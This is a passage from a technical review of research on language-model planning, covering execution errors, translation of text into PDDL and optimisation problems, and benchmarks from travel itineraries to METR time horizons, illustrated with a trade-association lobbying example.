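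A steady error rate would produce much of this collapse on its own, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A model that gets 99.73 percent of moves right would solve 71 percent of seven-disk towers, 50 percent of eight-disk towers, 25 percent of nine-disk towers and 6 percent of ten-disk towers. Plotted against the number of disks, these results look like a sudden loss of ability. But a steady error rate doesn't explain the drop in written reasoning, or why Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. If the error rate were steady, the first mistake should come at about the same point in both.

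Lawsen (2025) replied within days in a short comment, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Lawsen credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The comment makes three main objections, which differ considerably in quality.

The objection about River Crossing, another of the puzzles, is correct. Pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, and nobody may be left with someone else's partner unless their own is present. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues included these unsolvable cases and counted the models' answers as failures. But the objection doesn't invalidate all their River Crossing results, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves.

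Lawsen also argues that the models ran out of room to write their answers. But at about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for twelve disks, and nine disks need only about 5,000. In a corrected version of the comment, Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed well before the limit, and suggests that they stopped early rather than running out of room. Lawsen cites a replication on Twitter in which a model wrote that it would stop to keep the answer from getting too long. Stopping early could explain unfinished answers, but not illegal moves.

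Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a computer program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They did very well, using under 5,000 tokens each, although Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm result. The program is a standard exercise for students, so this mainly confirms that the models knew the method. It is compatible with Shojaee and colleagues' earlier finding that models could not carry out the method by hand even when they were given it. A model with access to a computer should write the program. But a lobbying campaign has no short rule that generates every step, so a model can't plan one this way.

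The most useful reply, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), came from the Spanish National Research Council. The researchers reran both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep each answer short, they asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, starting from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies took turns in a dialogue, they struggled from four disks onwards. Their usual failure was to move disks back and forth without breaking a rule.

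On River Crossing puzzles that had a solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro got as many as 100 pairs across in a boat that held four, which takes up to 200 moves. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where very few sequences of moves work. Length was therefore a poor guide to difficulty, since a short plan with little room for error could be harder than a long, repetitive one.

Apple's researchers seem to have been right that these models could not reliably carry out a long, simple procedure, and the output limit was not the main reason. Their suggestion that the models faced a fundamental barrier has held up less well. In later tests by Corrêa and colleagues, frontier models wrote valid plans without tools in domains where some plans run to more than a thousand steps. Those tests used different puzzles, so they don't show how well a current model would do on a ten-disk tower,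 but it is no longer plausible that models generally fail after a few hundred moves.

### Following a plan that someone else supplies

Sinha and colleagues think the dispute confused planning with execution. They argue that the models Apple tested had the right plan, because the models followed it correctly for many moves before going wrong. To measure execution alone, the researchers built a task that requires no planning. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the researchers name a word, and the model has to look up its number and add it to a running total. If "apple" is 35 and "chair" is −12, the correct totals after "apple" and then "chair" are 35 and 23.

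The first experiment used open models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time, but the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without a mistake. If it had been 99 percent accurate on every turn, its chance would have stayed above 50 percent until turn 69. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. The researchers counted an update as correct if the model added the right number, even to a wrong total, so the decline was not just the result of carrying old errors forward.

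To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation record so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Larger models handled long records better, but errors in the record still worsened their results, even for some models with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The researchers suggest that a model trained to continue text will also continue a pattern of mistakes. Telling the models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem, but deleting the earlier turns reduced it.

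Errors earlier in the record did not affect Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This is encouraging for long plans, because it removes one reason the simple formula would be too optimistic.

In the last experiment, models received many words at once and had to give the final total. The researchers measured how many words each model could handle while still being right at least 80 percent of the time. GPT-5 handled 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Large models that answered without any written reasoning handled at most six. Under the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet's to about one in 1,900. These models date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

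Adding numbers is an easy form of execution. The model never has to choose an action, and a long sum can be split into parts and added in any order, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. They regard success on the task as necessary but not sufficient for carrying out long real-world tasks. The experiment still makes it hard to blame every failed long plan on poor planning, and it suggests that pure execution errors are becoming rare in the best reasoning models.

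### Where invalid plans first break

*How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, August 2025) tested models on Blocksworld and Logistics problems from PlanBench, running each plan through a validator until an action was impossible. On average, the models' plans could be carried out for only 2.65 actions, while the plans a classical planner found for the same problems averaged 8.4. This suggests that slips at a steady rate are not the main problem, since they would make most invalid plans start well and go wrong somewhere in the middle.

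In Blocksworld, more than half of the weaker models' plans began with an illegal action. The seven stronger models wrote valid plans for between 26 percent (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and 94 percent (OpenAI's o4-mini) of the problems. Many of their plans could be carried out to the end, but most of those that couldn't failed at the first step. If errors were equally likely at every step, at most about a fifth of the failures in plans of about eight steps would have occurred at the first. The quality of the actions, which Armony and colleagues judged by their resemblance to the planner's, showed no clear decline over the course of a plan. These models therefore seem to have misread some problems from the outset and handled others correctly throughout.

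In one of the invalid plans, a small Qwen model began by lifting block *a* off block *c*, which was impossible because *b*, not *a*, was on *c*. The model had produced roughly the right pattern of moves for the wrong blocks. Swapping the names *a* and *b* throughout the plan and deleting two unnecessary steps would have made it valid.

Some failures were further from a solution. The researchers also had a classical planner take over after models had made at least some usable moves. In 52.3 percent of these cases, the planner still needed as many actions as an optimal plan from the original starting position, so the models' opening moves, though legal, had brought the goal no closer.

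Some of the first-action failures may not be planning errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote valid plans for only 31 percent of the Blocksworld problems, which is surprisingly low for a reasoning model because o1-preview had solved nearly all of PlanBench's Blocksworld set the year before. Armony and colleagues entered default values when a model produced no plan that they could evaluate, so missing or badly formatted answers could account for part of the result. All of the models are also at least a generation old, so these results don't show whether the rarer failures of current models still come at the first step.

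### Two abilities multiplied together

In a July 2026 study at Monash University, Huang and colleagues gave models 1,040 planning questions, 130 of each of eight kinds, covering 13 planning domains. A program checked the answers. The researchers then tested statistically whether a single planning ability could explain the pattern of right and wrong answers.

| What the model has to work out | Ability it mainly depends on |
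|---|---|
| which actions are possible now | checking single steps |
| what an action would change | checking single steps |
| where a proposed plan first goes wrong | checking single steps |
| which action to take next | a mixture, mostly checking single steps |
| which steps of a plan are unnecessary | neither strongly |
| which facts could ever become true | judging what can be reached |
| which action could never become possible | judging what can be reached |
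| which fact must come true in every valid plan | judging what can be reached |

The best simple explanation had two abilities, and success required both. In the statistical model, θ₁ and θ₂ stand for a language model's two abilities, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ for how much of each a question demands:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns the gap between an ability and the demand on it into a probability, which is 0.5 when the two are equal. Suppose a language model is 2 points above what a question demands on the first ability and 1 point below on the second. The two probabilities are 0.88 and 0.27, so its chance of answering correctly is 0.88 × 0.27, or 24 percent. Adding 2 points to the first ability raises this only to 26 percent, and no further improvement in that ability could raise it above 27 percent. Adding the 2 points to the second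 ability instead raises it to 64 percent.

Huang and colleagues compared this version, which multiplies the abilities, with one that adds them, so that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. The multiplying version correctly predicted 86.1 percent of answers withheld from the fitting, compared with 84.7 percent for both the adding version and a version with only one ability. The gain is modest, and the test's division of planning into eight kinds of question may have helped produce the two groups.

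The abilities differ more strikingly in how they vary with model size. Each unit increase in the logarithm of model size went with a rise of 4.34 points in the first ability and 0.07 in the second. Reasoning before answering went with a rise of 1.81 points in the first and a slight fall in the second. Letting the models keep notes in files, including a list of dead ends, gave a similar result. These are associations across a few model families, so they don't prove that size or reasoning caused the gains.

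One wrong answer illustrates the second ability. In a delivery problem, a model had to name an action that could never become possible. The intended answer was to unload an aeroplane at a place without an airport. The model instead named a flight that could have taken off immediately, because it had treated the aeroplane's starting point as the only airport. It never checked for other airports, although its notes included a reminder to do so.

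Huang and colleagues also gave Qwen3.5-27B information the models had lacked, a complete list of the facts that could come true. Its accuracy on questions about those facts rose from 55 to 70 percent. A partial list reduced it to 37 percent, apparently because the model treated the list as complete. The full list barely helped the model find impossible actions, with accuracy reaching only 10 percent, and did not help it identify facts that every valid plan must include. The experiment therefore supports their account for one of the three kinds of question, but the failures on the other two remain largely unexplained.

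These were all open models with at most 27 billion parameters, so the second ability may still improve in frontier models. Some questions were also so hard that nearly every model failed them, which makes small improvements difficult to detect.

### Dead ends and clumsy steps

The second ability matters because of dead ends, which are states from which no sequence of actions leads to the goal. The trade association reaches one if it waits for the meeting before filing. A clumsy step, such as drafting the amendment twice, is less serious because it makes the plan a few days longer but the association can still reach its goal.

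The wait is a legal action when the association takes it. If a validator checks the whole plan in advance, the association can still correct the order of the steps. An agent that checks each action only just before taking it will discover the problem after the deadline, even if it is excellent at checking single steps.

Dead ends also limit how much repair can achieve. Suppose a model makes a mistake at one step in 100, and half of its mistakes lead to dead ends. Even if it repairs all the others, one step in 200 still ruins the plan, and its chance of success falls to one half at about 138 steps, roughly twice as many as without repair.

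Many standard tests can't measure whether a model avoids irreversible mistakes. In Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi, the player can undo any legal move, so a model can always recover from a mistake. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a wrong move can make the puzzle unsolvable, so it is a better comparison for a process with deadlines.

A program that searches every reachable state would find the dead ends if someone described the problem to it correctly. Huang and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-27B to write such programs. Its programs listed the states correctly for only 325 of the 1,040 questions, and the model answered all 325 correctly. When asked which facts could ever become true, the model scored 35 percent with its own programs and 57 percent by reasoning alone. Most of the failures came from errors in the programs, which often described the problem incorrectly and so searched the wrong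 states.

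## From a free-text description to a plan that can be checked

A language model can write a plan directly from a free-text description, as most of the tests so far asked it to, or it can translate the description into a formal problem for a classical planner or another solver to solve. Researchers call this translation "formalisation". According to *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026), it is attractive because it separates interpreting the text from solving the resulting problem. It also gives language models the part of planning that Kambhampati and his colleagues thought they were better at, which is knowing what actions require. A sound planner that receives the right problem will not return a plan with a missed precondition, so if the plan is wrong, the translation must have been wrong.

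### NL2Plan, step by step

In LLM+P, an early system of this kind from 2023, Bo Liu and colleagues had the model write only half of the formal problem. A person supplied the domain file with the actions and their rules, and the model wrote the objects, the starting state and the goal. Gestrin, Kuhlmann and Seipp (2024), in *NL2Plan*, report that a version of LLM+P meant to work in any domain without examples solved no tasks at all. Their own system writes both files from a few sentences of text. GPT-4 carries out the first five steps and a classical planner the sixth. Applied to the trade association's amendment, they would go roughly like this:

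1. The model lists the types of object involved, such as amendments, members and committees.
2. It arranges them in a hierarchy, for instance by making "chair" a kind of "member".
3. It names the actions and describes each in ordinary language, including what the action requires.
4. It writes each action in PDDL, one at a time, with preconditions and effects, and defines new facts as it needs them. It then goes through all the actions again with the full list of facts available.
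5. It writes down the objects, the starting state and the goal.
6. The planner searches for a plan and returns either the plan or the message "No plan found".

During steps 4 and 5, a program also checks for formal errors, such as a fact that the model used but never defined, and sends the model up to eight error messages. At each of the first five steps, a person or a second copy of GPT-4 can comment on the result once. Gestrin and colleagues noticed in early trials that the model tended to accept whatever advice another copy gave it, so they put some bad advice into the examples in its prompt.

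The researchers tested NL2Plan on 15 tasks, which needed at least four, eight or twelve actions. GPT-4, planning directly, solved two and wrote doubtful plans for two more. NL2Plan solved ten. Three of the ten came from a variant of one domain in which the description told the model how to represent the main action. Without that variant, NL2Plan solved seven of twelve. In two domains, the researchers also added missing types, facts and actions by hand before the harder tasks. The improvement over GPT-4 is still large, but "a few sentences of text" slightly understates the help NL2Plan had.

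NL2Plan's failures were also more useful, because in two of the five it reported that it had found no plan, whereas GPT-4 planning alone always returned something. NL2Plan used about 100,000 tokens per task, compared with 630 for direct planning. Most of those tokens were used to write the actions, so a user who kept the domain file for a second task would need only about a seventh as many for that task.

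### Planning as optimisation

Models can also translate a description into formats other than PDDL. In *Planning Anything with Rigor*, Hao, Zhang and Fan (2024) had models write optimisation problems, in which a solver chooses values *x* that minimise a cost *f*(*x*) while satisfying constraints of the form *g*(*x*) ≤ 0 and *h*(*x*) = 0. In their main example, a company buys coffee beans from three suppliers, roasts them at two plants and ships the coffee to three cafés. The values are the amounts bought, roasted and shipped, the cost is the total bill, and one constraint is that no supplier can sell more than it has.

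The model first states the goal, the variables and the constraints in words. It then describes each variable in a fixed format and uses these descriptions to write a program, which a solver runs. Finally, the model uses the result to assess its earlier steps and rewrites the first one it marks as wrong. It can run this loop up to five times.

MIT News' *Researchers teach LLMs to solve complex planning challenges* reports an 85 percent success rate for the system, against 39 percent for the best baseline. The paper supports the first number but not the second. Across nine kinds of problem, the system found the best possible plan 83.7 percent of the time with GPT-4o and 86.8 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best baseline, o1-preview planning directly, managed about 46 percent. The system led it by 37.6 and 40.7 percentage points, which average about 39, so the article probably reported the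 size of the lead as the baseline's score.

The comparison also counts only optimal plans. If any workable plan counts, o1-preview averages about 72 percent and the system with GPT-4o about 87 percent, according to the paper's appendix. So much of the system's advantage came from finding the optimal plan rather than just a workable one. The solver seems to matter most when the problem involves a lot of arithmetic. When Hao and colleagues gave o1-preview the coffee problem already in mathematical form, it found the best answer only 34 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent from the description in words. A lobbying firm deciding how to divide its staff's time among twenty legislators would face a similar problem, if it had the necessary numbers.

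### Models that propose and checkers that reject

In 2024, Kambhampati and his colleagues proposed a different combination, called LLM-Modulo. The model still writes the plans, but external checkers test each one and return any faults to the model, which then tries again. The user sees only a plan that has passed the checks.

A checker can make a mediocre planner quite useful by rejecting its invalid plans, but the model still has to produce a valid one. GPT-4 wrote valid plans for about 35 percent of ordinary Blocksworld problems. If each attempt had that chance independently, at least one of five attempts would succeed 88 percent of the time (1 − 0.65⁵). Real attempts are not independent, because a model that misreads a problem once will often misread it again, although the checker's comments may help. On Mystery Blocksworld without a worked example, GPT-4 solved one problem in 600, so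 even five independent attempts would succeed less than one percent of the time.

Hao and colleagues object that systems like LLM-Modulo need checkers built for each task, which makes them hard to move to a new domain. If a committee's rules exist only as prose, somebody has to formalise them before a program can check a plan against them, so LLM-Modulo doesn't avoid the translation problem. Kambhampati and colleagues also allow language models to act as critics of a plan's quality, but *Planning in the Dark* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2025) points out that this still leaves the final decision to a human expert.

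### Can a model check its own work?

If models could reliably check their own plans and translations, much of this machinery would be unnecessary. For models that don't reason at length before answering, the evidence that they can is mixed. In NL2Plan, the second copy of GPT-4 reviewed the list of object types well, and its comments led to the removal of 88 percent of the invalid ones. In the next two steps, it approved everything or made comments that had no effect. It then commented on about half of the actions, and 21 percent of that advice was wrong. A quarter of its comments on starting states and goals were at least partly harmful. Gestrin and colleagues still consider the feedback a net benefit.

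Self-checking helped more in the MIT system. Without it, the share of optimal plans fell by 22 percentage points on the five optimisation tasks and by 12 points on the four tasks that required a sequence of steps. The effect varied widely between tasks. The score fell from 92 to 27 percent on staff scheduling but didn't change on assigning jobs to robots. Self-checking may have helped more in this system partly because the model reviews the solver's answer as well as its own work. A missing constraint is easy to overlook in a page of code, but the mistake is obvious when the solver's answer is to ship a negative amount of coffee. Even so, the model sometimes misdiagnosed the fault. In a task about robots carrying balls between rooms, it took coding errors as a sign that the plan needed more steps, and added a loop that made the program run forever.

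Reasoning models do some of this checking before they answer. Huang and Zhang (2024), in *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, read some of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning and found that the model stepped through its plan to test it. When the model got stuck, it tried to imitate the example output in the prompt. This checking probably accounts for some of the improvement in planning scores since 2024. But o1-preview, which also reasons at length, missed most of the impossible Blocksworld problems it was given, so it could not reliably tell whether a plan could exist.

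Some researchers still add a separate check for reasoning models. *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models* (Saraiva and Kirste, workshop at the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling, 2026) describes a system that intercepts the model's first request to run the planner and tells the model to compare the formal problem with the user's description. Only a second request goes through. The translations were almost always right, but that result doesn't show how much the check contributed.

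None of these experiments asked a model to accept or reject its own finished plans and then compared its verdicts with a validator's. It is therefore plausible that reasoning models can now check their own plans, but the evidence is indirect. Better reasoning also may not help a model catch mistakes caused by missing information. A model that didn't know about the committee's filing deadline when it wrote the plan probably won't know about it when it reviews the plan.

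### A perfect plan for the wrong problem

Suppose a model translates the association's memo into PDDL correctly, except that it leaves out the rule that the association can file only while the window is open. Drafting still has to come before securing a sponsor, and both before filing, but waiting for the meeting can now come anywhere before the last step. Four orders of the five actions are valid under these rules, and in three of them the association misses the deadline. All four are equally long, so a planner looking for the shortest plan could return any of them, and a validator that used the same file would approve them all.

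Other slips in the same translation would have different results:

| Slip in the translation | What the planner returns |
|---|---|
| Filing doesn't require an open window | one of four plans, three of which miss the deadline |
| Waiting doesn't close the window | one of the same four plans |
| Filing doesn't put the amendment on file | no plan |
| The starting state doesn't say that the window is open | no plan |
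| The goal is only to have the amendment on file | a plan that stops before the meeting |

Mistakes that make the rules too strict tend to leave the planner without a plan, so the user finds out that something is wrong. Mistakes that make the rules too loose, or the goal too easy, produce a plan that looks as good as a correct one. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* lists undeclared objects, inconsistently used facts and incomplete starting facts as typical mistakes, and says that running a planner reliably exposes them. That seems right for those mistakes, but a planner would not expose a forgotten deadline.

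The MIT experiments include cases of the second type. The model sometimes left out the constraint that a plant can't roast more beans than it receives, or that it can't ship more coffee than it roasts. The solver then found a very cheap plan in which the company delivered coffee without buying or roasting any beans. In a small test on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the model's program stated which squares were next to each other but didn't always state that all other pairs were not. The solver then treated distant squares as neighbours, because that gave a shorter solution. An optimiser is particularly likely to find such gaps, since plans that break a rule often score better than plans that follow it.

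### How often the translation is wrong

Huang and Zhang had models write complete PDDL files, given only the names of the actions and the things each one involves. They used 100 problems from each of several domains, ran a planner on the files, and checked the resulting plans against the true rules. On ordinary Blocksworld, with a description that spelled out every precondition and effect, GPT-4o's files led to a plan for 64 problems, and 60 of those plans were correct. GPT-4o solved 33 when it planned directly. On Mystery Blocksworld, its files gave correct plans for 70 problems, and it solved none directly. Strange names do little harm when the model only has to translate, because it can copy a word like "harmony" into the file without relying on its meaning.

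So when GPT-4o's files produced a plan, it was nearly always right, and only four of its 40 failures gave no sign of an error. This is better than the amendment example might suggest. But the smaller GPT-4o-mini often wrote files that produced a wrong plan. On a harder domain about mixing cocktails, with twelve actions, every model scored close to zero. Formalising also did not always work better than planning directly. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini was already a strong planner and did not benefit in the same way, and DeepSeek-R1 did better planning directly on the more complex tasks.

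Models also did worse as the wording of the description became more natural. Huang and Zhang wrote the Blocksworld and Logistics rules at three levels of naturalness. The most formal version listed which facts had to be true before each action and which facts the action made true or false. The most natural version gave general rules, such as that the robot arm can move only the top block of a stack. Models did worse with natural text partly because it leaves things unsaid. A person who reads that a block is on top of a stack knows that nothing is on it, but the models often failed to write this down, which led to either no plan or a wrong one.

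At the same ICAPS workshop, Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu measured the translations piece by piece in *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*. Nine models wrote domain files for about 100 domains, using three methods. When a model wrote the whole file at once, a parser could read 32 percent of the files on average. Writing one action at a time raised this to between 61 and 65 percent. After up to three rounds of corrections based on error messages, the parser could read 87 to 93 percent.

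The files were better in form than in content. Tantakoun and colleagues scored each part of an action from 0 to 100 using F1, which penalises both missing and superfluous items. After corrections, preconditions averaged between 57 and 64, depending on the method, and effects between 61 and 70. Unreadable files seem to have counted as zero, so the readable ones alone averaged roughly 66 to 69 for preconditions. Tantakoun and colleagues suggest that descriptions usually state what an action does but only imply what it requires.

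This finding is the most worrying one for political planning, because a planner can't detect a missing precondition. The score is limited evidence, since it doesn't distinguish missing preconditions from unnecessary ones, and a file that differs from the reference version may still produce correct plans. But the error messages gave the models little help with missing preconditions. With one of the methods, corrections reduced syntax errors from 175 to 43, while errors such as giving an action the wrong type of object rose from 35 to 40. A forgotten precondition wouldn't have appeared in either count, because a file without it is still well formed. More than three rounds of correction made the files worse.

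Models do far better when the rules are already written. Saraiva and Kirste supplied the rules in a domain file and asked two open models, Qwen 3.5 and GPT-OSS, to enter only the objects, starting facts and goals. The models added each item through a tool that immediately rejected invalid entries, instead of writing PDDL. Across 2,550 problems, 98 to 100 percent of the translations matched the true problem exactly, even though the largest problems had more than 350 items. The descriptions came from fixed templates, which must have helped.

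In *Scaling LLM Planning*, Kang (2025) tested both routes on NL2Flow, a generator of small office workflows. In one example, an employee registers for a conference, applies for a visa and books a taxi, and some steps need information that others produce. The 2,296 test problems were simpler, and none needed more than eight steps. The best model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote a valid plan directly for 85 percent of the solvable problems (the abstract gives 86). All the models had trouble recognising the unsolvable ones. When translating the description into JSON, a common data format, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 made no mistakes, while three other models failed to produce valid JSON more than 90 percent of the time.

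Huang and Zhang had found that the same Llama model couldn't write a single solvable PDDL file. The tasks were different, but the contrast suggests that some failures in PDDL studies come from an unfamiliar notation and would disappear with a better format, though errors in preconditions would probably remain.

### What ordinary text leaves out

Free text is harder to translate in practice than in most of these studies, where the text began as a formal problem. Kang's program generated each workflow in structured form before putting it into words, so translating it back lost nothing. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues had GPT-5 write their English task descriptions from PDDL files, with the exact names of all actions and objects. One description says that a server "must have available space" and defines this in brackets in terms of load and capacity. Few memos are that explicit, and an experienced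 lobbyist writing to a colleague may not mention the filing window because both know about it. The model then has to supply the rule from general knowledge or find it elsewhere.

Facts about the current situation can be missing as well. In classical PDDL, any fact not listed in the starting state counts as false, so if the memo doesn't mention whether the window is open, a literal translation treats it as closed. NL2Flow handles such gaps better than most tests because its plans can include steps that ask the user for missing information. A plan that asks for something the user can't provide counts as invalid. But the unknown items are specified in advance in the problem, whereas a lobbyist's assistant would first have to notice that something was missing.

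Goals are easier to translate, at least when the system already has a description of the domain. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) used goals that video game testers had written informally in their own words, which makes it one of the more realistic tests. All six models translated more than 92 percent of the goals correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96 percent. Ambiguous wording caused some of the remaining errors.

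Ambiguity was a bigger problem in the coffee example. One type of question was why the company used a certain supplier for a certain plant. The model was supposed to work out what would happen without that supplier, but it sometimes calculated the case with the supplier included, which Hao and colleagues admit is a reasonable reading. Replacing the general examples in the prompt with one worked example of the right type of question raised the system's average score on the coffee problems by 24 points. "Get our amendment a fair hearing" could similarly mean a place on the agenda, a debate or a vote, and each would be a different goal in the formal problem.

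*Planning in the Dark* treats this as a reason to produce more than one translation. Huang and colleagues have several copies of a model write alternative versions of each action. They then filter out versions that match the description poorly and rank the resulting plans. They trained the filter partly on damaged versions of correct actions, including some with one fact removed, so it might well detect that the model had left out a deadline. But it compares each version only with the description, so it can't detect that the description itself left one out.

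A lobbying firm would probably do best with the older arrangement from LLM+P, in which a person who knows the procedure writes the domain file and the model fills in the details of each bill. Writing that file takes work. In an earlier study that Huang and colleagues cite, an expert needed 59 rounds of corrections to fix a model's version of a single domain. But a committee's formal procedure changes much less often than the bills it considers, so the firm could reuse the file many times.

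## Open-ended plans: how they are judged and carried out

A validator needs complete rules, which don't exist for most of a lobbying campaign. A committee's procedure sets the deadline for an amendment, but it doesn't determine whether the association should approach the chair or a junior member first, or how much it should concede to win an ally. Researchers judge such plans by counting how many stated requirements each one meets, asking experienced people to rate it, or having an agent carry it out and looking at the result. A bad plan can do well on any of these tests, for different reasons.

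### Itineraries and checklists

Travel is a common test case for counting requirements, since most people can plan a trip and a program can check the result. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. Each request gives a budget, and the harder ones add requirements about rooms, food or transport. The agent searches a fixed database of about four million records, including flights, restaurants and hotels. A script checks the finished plan against the request and eight common-sense rules, such as not sending the traveller to the same restaurant twice. Graduate students had already written a passing plan for every request, taking about 12 minutes per plan.

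GPT-4 Turbo, the best model tested, returned a plan for 93 percent of the 1,000 test requests, but for only 0.6 percent of the requests did the plan pass every check. When the researchers supplied all the necessary information, so that the model only had to plan, the rate rose to 4.4 percent. In this easier version, its plans met 81 percent of the common-sense rules, but only 15 percent of the plans met all eight. An average score across requirements can therefore make a model look far more useful than it is. GPT-4 Turbo did especially badly on budgets and hotels' minimum stays, which depend on the whole itinerary and can't be settled one booking at a time.

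*NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) removed the need to search by putting flight connections, driving times or calendars in the prompt. It asked models to plan a trip, schedule a day of meetings with friends, or find a time when several people are free. In one trip problem, someone has 14 days in which to spend seven days in Reykjavik, four in London and five in Bucharest, and has to meet a friend in Bucharest between day 10 and day 14. Direct flights connect only Reykjavik with London and London with Bucharest. The stays add up to 16 days, so each of the two travel days has to count as a day in both cities. The only solution is Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14.

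Gemini 1.5 Pro did best on the trip-planning tasks, solving 34.8 percent, but no model solved even 5 percent of those with ten cities. GPT-4 did best on the meeting-planning tasks, solving 47 percent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did best on the calendar-scheduling tasks, solving 48.9 percent.

These scores are out of date. None of the models tested reasoned at length before answering, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has since matched classical planners on formal problems much larger than a ten-city trip. Current reasoning models would probably do better when the prompt contains everything they need.

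A later benchmark, TravelBench, is harder in ways that matter more for a professional's assistant. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) describes its three kinds of task, which use real users' requests and ten travel tools. In the first, the model has to solve the request alone. In the second, it has to draw out the user's unstated preferences over several turns of conversation. A lobbyist's client is also unlikely to begin by listing every concession they would accept. In the third, the model has to recognise that it can't fulfil the request.

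Passing every check shows only that a plan meets the written requirements. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people's ideas of common sense differ, and their test would fail an itinerary that uses the same restaurant every night, even if the traveller would be happy with it. An itinerary can also satisfy every rule and be exhausting. For the trade association, a script could confirm that a plan names a sponsor, stays within the budget and meets the filing deadline, but it could not detect that the sponsor and the committee chair haven't spoken for years.

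### What investors liked

The main reason to ask experienced people for ratings is that they might know about the sponsor and the chair. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, collected ratings of business plans. They obtained 309 applications to a European startup accelerator, a programme that gives young companies money, advice and office space. From the complete applications in English, they randomly chose five that the accelerator had accepted and five that it had rejected. They gave GPT-3.5 each entrepreneur's description of the problem, and it wrote the rest of the plan, including the solution, the market and how the company would reach its customers.

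The researchers then recruited 250 people in the United States with experience investing through angel syndicates, venture capital or private equity funds. Each person rated ten plans, seeing either the entrepreneur's version or GPT-3.5's, without labels. The researchers had first used a language model to correct the entrepreneurs' grammar and spelling so that errors would not affect the ratings.

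The evaluators rated GPT-3.5's plans 0.14 standard deviations higher on average, a small difference. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen GPT-3.5 plan would beat a randomly chosen entrepreneur's plan about 54 percent of the time. Evaluators recommended accepting 57 percent of the entrepreneurs' plans and about 62 percent of GPT-3.5's. They rated GPT-3.5's versions 0.29 standard deviations higher than the applications that the accelerator had rejected, but no higher than those it had accepted.

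GPT-3.5 was already old when the evaluators did this work in February 2024, so it's impressive that its plans compared well with those of successful applicants. But the plans addressed only ten business problems, and an entrepreneur had already identified each one. Finding a problem worth solving may be the harder part of starting a company, just as a lobbyist may find it harder to identify a winnable amendment than to write the memo about it.

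The more basic limitation is that nobody started the companies. Csaszar and colleagues tested whether the ratings were informative, and found that evaluators scored the accepted entrepreneurs' plans roughly 0.6 standard deviations higher than the rejected ones. This shows that the evaluators and the accelerator liked similar applications, but not that either could tell which companies would succeed, because the accelerator was also choosing before anyone knew. If a confident paragraph about market size impressed both groups, they would agree but could both be wrong. A language model trained on many business plans should be good at producing such paragraphs. Annotators had a similar difficulty with a much easier task when they approved most of GPT-3's household plans, few of which a simulator could run.

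In a second study, Csaszar and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 138 plans from a startup competition. Its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with those of the venture capitalists and angel investors on the judging panels. The correlation was highest for finances (0.57) and lowest for innovation (0.21).

They also report that the model agreed with the judges more closely (0.51) than individual judges agreed with one another (0.25), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This comparison favors the model because the first figure uses the average of about four judges, which is less noisy than one person's score. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, one judge would agree with a separate panel of four at about 0.38, and two such panels would agree with each other at about 0.57. GPT-3.5 therefore did better than a single extra judge would and slightly worse than a second panel would. It would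 be a cheap way to sort through hundreds of draft strategies, but it would still only predict what judges like.

Much newer models have done worse with more demanding judges. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update to its capability tests, includes a task in which models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff design evaluations for a living, whereas Csaszar's evaluators were judging companies outside their own work and had no money at stake. That may explain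 part of the contrast, although the tasks were also very different.

### Tasks measured in human hours

METR's best-known measure avoids ratings by having agents carry tasks out. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's length. An agent then tries every task six times, and a fitted curve relates its success to the length of the task:

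P(success) = σ(*β* × (ln *H* − ln *t*))

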